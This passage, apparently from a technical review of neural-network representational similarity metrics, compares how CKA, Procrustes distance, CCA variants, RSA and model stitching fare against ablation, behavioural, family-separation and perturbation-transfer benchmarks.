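Suppose the distance between A and B is 0.5. One ablation moves B by 0.1 and does little damage, and another moves it by 0.2 and disables the network. Distance from the intact B ranks the two ablations correctly by damage. Distance from A may not, because the mildly damaged network could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 away and the disabled one from 0.3 to 0.7, so the disabled network may be closer to A. This could happen if the units silenced in the disabled network carried something that A had never learned to represent.

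Distances measured after ablation also do not show what counts as a large distance between separate networks. A Procrustes distance of 0.2 may be large between a network and its damaged copy but small between two networks with different starting weights. A threshold chosen from ablations would then classify almost every pair of separate networks as different, including pairs with the same accuracy.

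Poor sensitivity, by contrast, is likely to get worse when a metric compares separate networks. A metric that barely responds when an ablation disables a network is comparing two copies that differ only by the ablation. Between separate networks, the same loss of information would be one difference among many and harder to detect.

The output layer is a partial exception, because its units stand for the same classes in every network. Ansuini and colleagues compared the output layers of their pruned and original networks entry by entry, using cosine similarity. On CIFAR-10, the values ranged from 0.80 to 0.97 and still distinguished the later rounds of pruning, whose CKA scores clustered around 0.79.

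A researcher could bring the ablation test closer to ordinary use by silencing groups of units in network B and measuring its distance from the intact network A each time. The researcher would still control the damage to B, but a successful metric would have to track that damage despite the differences between the two networks. Repeating the test with several choices of A would show how much the result depends on the comparison network.

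## Other ground truths and whether they agree

Several groups have tested the metrics on separate networks instead of ablated copies of one network, and each group used its own standard for when two networks count as alike. Their results agree more on the weakness of CCA than on which metric is best.

### Six tests in one benchmark

The ReSi benchmark (Klabunde et al., ICLR 2025) applies six tests to 24 similarity metrics. It covers 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs, and mostly uses the last hidden layer.

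Two of the benchmark's tests rely on "grounding by prediction", the principle that networks with different predictions should have different representations. For each dataset, Klabunde and colleagues trained ten networks that differed only in their random seeds, giving 45 pairs. They correlated each pair's representational similarity with its difference in accuracy and, in a second test, with its difference in output on individual inputs. The second test is finer because two networks that are both 90 per cent accurate can disagree on as many as 20 per cent of the images.

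The other four tests use grounding by design. In three of them, the researchers train groups of networks that ought to differ and check whether a metric gives higher scores within groups than between them. The groups differ in how random their training labels were, how much an artificial feature in the training data leaked the correct label, or how much the researchers altered the training inputs to make the networks robust. The fourth test uses the layers of a single network and requires similarity to fall as the layers get further apart.

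The table gives some results for ResNet18 on 100 ImageNet classes. The columns for accuracy, output and layer order contain Spearman correlations. The other three columns contain the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every pair of networks from the same group scores higher than every pair from different groups. With five groups of five networks, random scores would give about 0.17.

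| Metric | Accuracy | Output | Random labels | Leaked labels | Altered inputs | Layer order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.36 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| PWCCA | −0.02 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| SVCCA | 0.29 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Jaccard similarity | −0.11 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.55 |

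Jaccard similarity measures how much an image's nearest neighbours overlap between two layers. Each layer gives a list of the images whose activations are most similar to that image's. The image's score is the number of neighbours in both lists divided by the number in either. If each list has ten neighbours and six are in both, the score is 6/14, or 0.43.

CKA has or ties for the highest score in five of the six columns, but it ranked eighth of 24 across all the image tests, where Jaccard similarity did best. CKA came first for language models and 11th for graphs. Procrustes distance was in the top half in all three domains but led none. Results on a single test can also vary widely between networks. PWCCA ordered the layers of BERT and of a graph network perfectly but scored 0.11 on ResNet18.

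No metric performed best in every test, and Klabunde and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose one to suit the task. But they found that the CCA family generally did worse than metrics that align two representations, compare image-by-image tables or compare neighbours, which is also what the 2024 ablation test found.

The tests based on predictions are the closest to ablation because they use the networks' own outputs, but their correlations are low. Networks that differ only in their seeds vary little in accuracy, and the 45 pairs drawn from ten networks are not independent. The tests by design give higher scores but are less directly related to function, since their groups are defined by how the networks were trained. Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that two networks with identical behaviour could still differ inside.

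### Networks that make the same mistakes

Using a wider range of networks tests a metric against more differences in behaviour. In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) compared 19 vision models on 20 image datasets. The models ranged from AlexNet to recent transformers, and some had random, untrained weights. Some datasets kept the ImageNet classes but changed the pictures, for example to silhouettes, while others set new tasks such as recognising flowers.

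For each dataset, they trained a linear readout on every network's activations, mostly from the layer before the output, and compared the readouts' decisions. This measures decodability, because the readouts replace the networks' own output layers. Comparing decisions gives more detail than comparing probe accuracy, because it includes which pictures the readouts get wrong.

One of their scores is Cohen's kappa,

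$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pictures that both readouts get right or both get wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance from their accuracies. Suppose two readouts are each right on 80 of 100 pictures. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 64 pictures and both wrong on 4, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.68. If they actually match on 90 pictures, kappa is 0.69. A comparison of accuracies would show no difference between them at all.

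Bo and colleagues averaged their behavioural scores and correlated the result with each similarity metric over all pairs of networks. The mean correlation was 0.70 for Procrustes distance, 0.66 for linear CKA and 0.22 for CCA. It was 0.53 for representational similarity analysis (RSA), a neuroscience method that correlates two tables of dissimilarities between images, and 0.30 for linear predictivity, which measures how well a linear regression predicts one network's activations from another's.

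This is the best result for Procrustes distance and CKA on any set of separate image networks described here, but the untrained networks probably account for part of it. Bo and colleagues also measured how well each metric separates trained from untrained networks, using the statistic

$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{within}} - \mu_{\text{between}}}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\sigma^2_{\text{within}} + \sigma^2_{\text{between}}\right)}}.$$

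Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the similarity scores, computed separately for pairs within a group and pairs from different groups. If the means are 0.8 and 0.5 and both standard deviations are 0.1, then $d'$ is 3. For trained against untrained networks, the average $d'$ was 3.73 with Procrustes distance, 0.57 with CCA and 0.55 with linear predictivity. Behaviour also separated these two groups clearly.

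A metric can do well in such a mixture without distinguishing one trained network from another. If four of the 19 networks are untrained, there are 105 pairs of trained networks and 60 mixed pairs. Suppose behavioural agreement averages 0.7 in the trained pairs and 0.1 in the mixed pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both. A metric that returned 1 for every trained pair and 0 for every mixed pair would have a correlation of about 0.94 with behaviour over these 165 pairs, but it would show no correlation among the trained networks alone. The real metrics return finer scores, but their correlations with behaviour among trained networks could be well below 0.70. Bo and colleagues name the focus on coarse distinctions as a limit of their study.

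### Sorting networks into families

A study with two of the same researchers dropped behaviour from the criterion. In *Measuring the Measures*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) scored each metric by how well it grouped 35 trained vision models into six families, defined by architecture and by whether training used labels. They did not test CKA.

| Metric | $d'$ | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|
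| RSA | 3.95 | 0.926 |
| Soft matching | 3.59 | 0.899 |
| Procrustes distance | 3.03 | 0.898 |
| Linear predictivity | 2.02 | 0.814 |

Soft matching pairs units between two networks, and splits a unit among several partners if one layer has more units. The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a metric rates a random pair of networks from the same family as more similar than a random pair from different families. By that measure, soft matching and Procrustes distance are practically tied, so their order is less certain than it appears from the $d'$ column.

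The two studies rank RSA and Procrustes distance in opposite order, but linear predictivity does poorly in both. Wu and colleagues attribute its low score to its flexibility, since an unconstrained regression can find a good fit between quite different networks.

It isn't clear that a high score on this test is desirable. In the study by Bo and colleagues, soft matching separated architectures with an average $d'$ of 1.61, while no behavioural measure exceeded 0.61. A metric that separates architectures sharply may therefore be responding to differences that hardly affect what the networks do. If the goal is to compare function, that would be poor specificity as Ding and colleagues (2021) define it. Wu and colleagues concede that their criterion rests on human intuition and that networks from different families may converge on similar representations.

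### Joining two networks

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced it in 2015. A researcher takes the front of network $f$, up to layer $i$, and the back of network $g$, after layer $j$, and joins them with a small trained layer $T$:

$$h(x) = g_{>j}\big(T(f_{\le i}(x))\big).$$

Training adjusts only $T$ and leaves the weights of both networks fixed. In convolutional networks, $T$ usually applies the same linear map to the channels at every position and adds a constant to each output channel. Between two layers of 64 channels each, $T$ has 64 × 64 + 64 = 4,160 trainable parameters. The score is the accuracy of the stitched network divided by that of $g$, so a stitched accuracy of 81 per cent and an original accuracy of 90 per cent give a score of 0.9.

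The downstream network keeps its trained weights, as in an ablation test, but $T$ can make up for some changes that would otherwise disable the network, such as the loss of one of two identical units.

There are two common ways to train $T$. Task loss matching adjusts $T$ so that the stitched network classifies as well as possible. Direct matching ignores the labels and brings $T(f_{\le i}(x))$ as close as possible to $g$'s own activations, $g_{\le j}(x)$.

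Early studies stitched together networks trained under different settings with little loss of accuracy, and took this as evidence that successful networks have functionally similar representations. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) gives some theoretical support for a link between stitching and the similarity metrics. It bounds the error of a stitched network in terms of kernel alignment, the family of measures that includes CKA. But Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2022) found in *Model Stitching* that stitching a late layer of one network into a much earlier layer of another could also give high accuracy, even though the two layers seem unlikely to have similar representations.

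Balogh and Jelasity traced this to task loss matching. They stitched each of ten ResNet18 networks to itself, joining every block to every other, and checked whether each block scored as most similar to itself, as it should. CKA, Procrustes distance, PWCCA and direct matching identified the correct block every time, but task loss matching did so only 64 per cent of the time, and 24 per cent on small vision transformers.

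They suspected that the trained layer $T$ was producing activations that were unlike the receiving network's normal ones but happened to give the right answers. To test this, they trained a detector for each layer to tell its normal activations from unusual ones. In most cases, the detector could completely separate the activations produced by task loss matching from the normal ones. This happened even for some blocks stitched to themselves, where $T$ had started as a map that changes nothing. Direct matching gave high scores only where the stitched activations looked normal.

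Balogh and Jelasity therefore recommend direct matching. In their repeat of the 2021 tests, the accuracy of directly matched networks had a Spearman correlation of at least 0.86 with differences in probe accuracy in all 12 combinations of test, architecture and dataset. None of the three standard metrics was that consistent. Balogh and Jelasity still accept a failure under task loss matching as evidence that two layers are functionally different. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, are more sceptical, because training may have failed to find a good $T$.

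### Stitching noise into a classifier

Smith and colleagues challenged a different conclusion, namely that two networks which can be stitched together must have captured similar information. They coloured the backgrounds of MNIST digits and trained some networks to classify by shape and others by colour. A network trained only on plain patches of colour could be stitched into one trained on grey digits. The stitched network was 100 per cent accurate on colour patches, compared with 99 per cent for the digit network on its own task.

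They then replaced the front network with synthetic activations. For each class, they drew a random vector and added random noise to it to represent many imaginary images. They trained a stitching layer to connect these activations to a ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet. The classifier's accuracy on them was below 5 per cent when they were stitched in before either of the first two blocks, 96.6 per cent before the third block, and 100 per cent before later blocks. The intact network is 76.1 per cent accurate on real photographs.

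Linear algebra explains why this works near the output. The final classifier of ResNet-50 receives 2,048 numbers, so even 1,000 random class vectors are almost certainly linearly independent. A linear map can therefore send each vector to any point, and training only has to find a map that sends each cluster to a point the classifier assigns to the matching class. The same freedom makes it possible to scramble the labels. Smith and colleagues stitched a digit network to itself so that it called every 0 a 1, every 1 a 2 and so on, with full accuracy at the later layers.

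They argue that stitching succeeds when the classes form well-separated clusters, whatever information separates them. Accuracy fell when they increased the noise around each cluster. Under task loss matching, the stitching layer and the back network therefore act together much like a probe, and the score reflects decodability more than what either network uses.

CKA and Procrustes distance have the same weakness in an extreme case. Suppose two layers each map all images of a class to a single point, and the points for different classes are all equally far apart. After centring and normalising, their image-by-image tables are identical, so CKA is 1 and Procrustes distance is 0, even if one layer sorts the images by shape and the other by colour. Random vectors with many entries are nearly equidistant, so these metrics could rate clusters of noise as very similar to the last layers of a good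 classifier. Smith and colleagues did not test these metrics, though they suggest that their criticism may extend beyond stitching.

How much this matters depends on what "function" means. If it means only a network's answers on a given set of images, the shape and colour networks are alike on digits whose colour always matches their shape. But they give different answers when colour and shape don't match, so a researcher who wants to predict how a network will behave on new images needs a test that can distinguish the two.

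Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, tried to build a stitching test that depends on whether two networks rely on the same features. They start from random noise and adjust it until the front network gives it almost the same activations as a real image. Then they train the stitching layer on these synthetic images, using the unstitched back network's outputs on these images as targets, and test on ordinary images. If both networks rely on the same features, the back network will treat a synthetic image much like the real one. If the front network relies on a coloured pixel and the back network on the shape of a cat, the synthetic image may contain the pixel but no cat, in which case the stitching layer learns from useless targets.

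In their CIFAR-10 experiments, ordinary stitching gave high similarity scores in the deep layers between a network that relied on such pixels and a normal one. With the synthetic images, the similarity quickly fell to chance, while two normal networks with different seeds remained much more alike. The method fails if the targets are the true labels, because those labels fit the synthetic images regardless of how the back network responds to them. Athanasiadis and colleagues also admit that there is no "oracle" for functional similarity, so their argument depends on the method giving sensible results where the networks' cues are known.

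### Carrying a change from one network to another

Stitching replaces all of a layer's activations at once. A more targeted intervention is to make a small change in one network, transfer it to another, and check whether both outputs change in the same way. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) applies this to four pairings of layers from Pythia, a family of language models.

The first step is to fit a linear map $W$ that predicts the activations of model B from those of model A. The researchers then add a change $\delta$ to A's activations at one position in a text and the translated change $W\delta$ to B's activations at the same position:

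$$\Delta_A = A(h_A + \delta) - A(h_A), \qquad \Delta_B = B(h_B + W\delta) - B(h_B).$$

Here $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the original activations, and $A(\cdot)$ and $B(\cdot)$ are the outputs that the rest of each model computes from them. If $W$ matches directions that play the same role in both models, the two output changes should correlate. The comparison requires the models to share a vocabulary. Image classifiers with the same classes would meet an equivalent condition, but the paper tests only language models and protein sequence models.

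The researchers ran 480 interventions for each pairing, then repeated them after degrading the map in various ways. The table gives medians over the four pairings. $R^2$ is the share of variance in B's activations that the map predicts on new text, and a negative value means the map does worse than always predicting the average.

| Map from A to B | $R^2$ | Linear CKA | Correlation of output changes |
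|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted map | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Same map, randomly rotated | −0.96 | 0.61 | −0.01 |
| Map fitted to shuffled pairs | −0.04 | 0.61 | 0.00 |

A random rotation ruins the map but leaves CKA unchanged, because CKA is calculated from the two sets of activations without any map between them. This isn't a flaw in CKA, which doesn't measure which direction in A corresponds to which in B, but it does mean that a high CKA score shouldn't be cited as support for a particular correspondence. Procrustes distance has the same limitation as a score, but calculating it also produces a best rotation, which a researcher could use as $W$ and test in this way.

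A map can also transfer effects accurately without predicting activations well. In the protein models, the fitted map had a median $R^2$ of only 0.47, yet the output changes had a median correlation of 1.00 to two decimals. The map evidently captured the parts of the activations that mattered for the output and missed much of the rest. An overall distance between activations would count both.

This design avoids the main limitation of using ablation to judge metrics, because it intervenes in two separate networks and still scores their own outputs. So far, researchers have used it to judge maps, not to compare metrics. Comparing metrics would require many pairs of networks (four are too few), a fitted map for each pair, and a rank correlation between each metric's scores and how well the changes transfer.

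### How the rankings compare

CCA and its variants do worse than Procrustes distance and CKA in the ablation test, in the comparison of readouts by Bo and colleagues, and in most of ReSi. Because these tests are so different, their agreement is fairly good evidence against using CCA as a general guide to function in image networks. The exception is the test that deletes low-variance components. When Balogh and Jelasity repeated it on ImageNet, PWCCA had the highest correlation of the three standard metrics for both architectures, at 0.92 for ResNet18 and 0.95 for the vision transformer.

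Whether Procrustes distance or CKA does better depends on the test. Procrustes distance is slightly ahead with Bo and colleagues' readouts, and CKA is ahead on ResNet18 in the ReSi results above. Neither lead is large or consistent enough to choose between them. Some metrics that do best elsewhere, such as Jaccard similarity and soft matching, are missing from many of the comparisons.

| Yardstick | What counts as function | Networks compared | Metrics it favours |
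|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical tests of Ding and colleagues | Accuracy of new probes; accuracy on unfamiliar data | Different seeds and layers; layers with deleted components | Procrustes distance on average for BERT, by a small margin |
| Ablation test of Hayne and colleagues | Performance with fixed weights; decodability | One network and its damaged copies | Procrustes distance and CKA, with a smaller lead for performance |
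| ReSi, by prediction (Klabunde and colleagues) | Accuracy and individual outputs | Same architecture, different seeds | For outputs: Jaccard similarity on images, distance correlation on text, RSA on graphs |
| ReSi, by design (Klabunde and colleagues) | No direct measure; differences in training or depth | Groups with different training; layers of one network | No consistent winner |
| Behavioural comparison (Bo and colleagues) | Decisions of new linear readouts | 19 vision models, some untrained | Procrustes distance, then CKA |
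| Family separation (Wu and colleagues) | No measure of function; family membership | 35 trained vision models | RSA, then soft matching; CKA not included |
| Stitching by task loss | Accuracy of the back network after a trained joining layer | Any two networks with a common task | No ranking; noise can score highly |
| Stitching on synthetic images (Athanasiadis and colleagues) | Agreement with the back network's outputs | Image classifiers that rely on the same or different cues | No ranking |
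| Perturbation transfer (*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*) | Matching changes in output | Pairs of language or protein models | No ranking; CKA cannot tell a good map from a rotated one |
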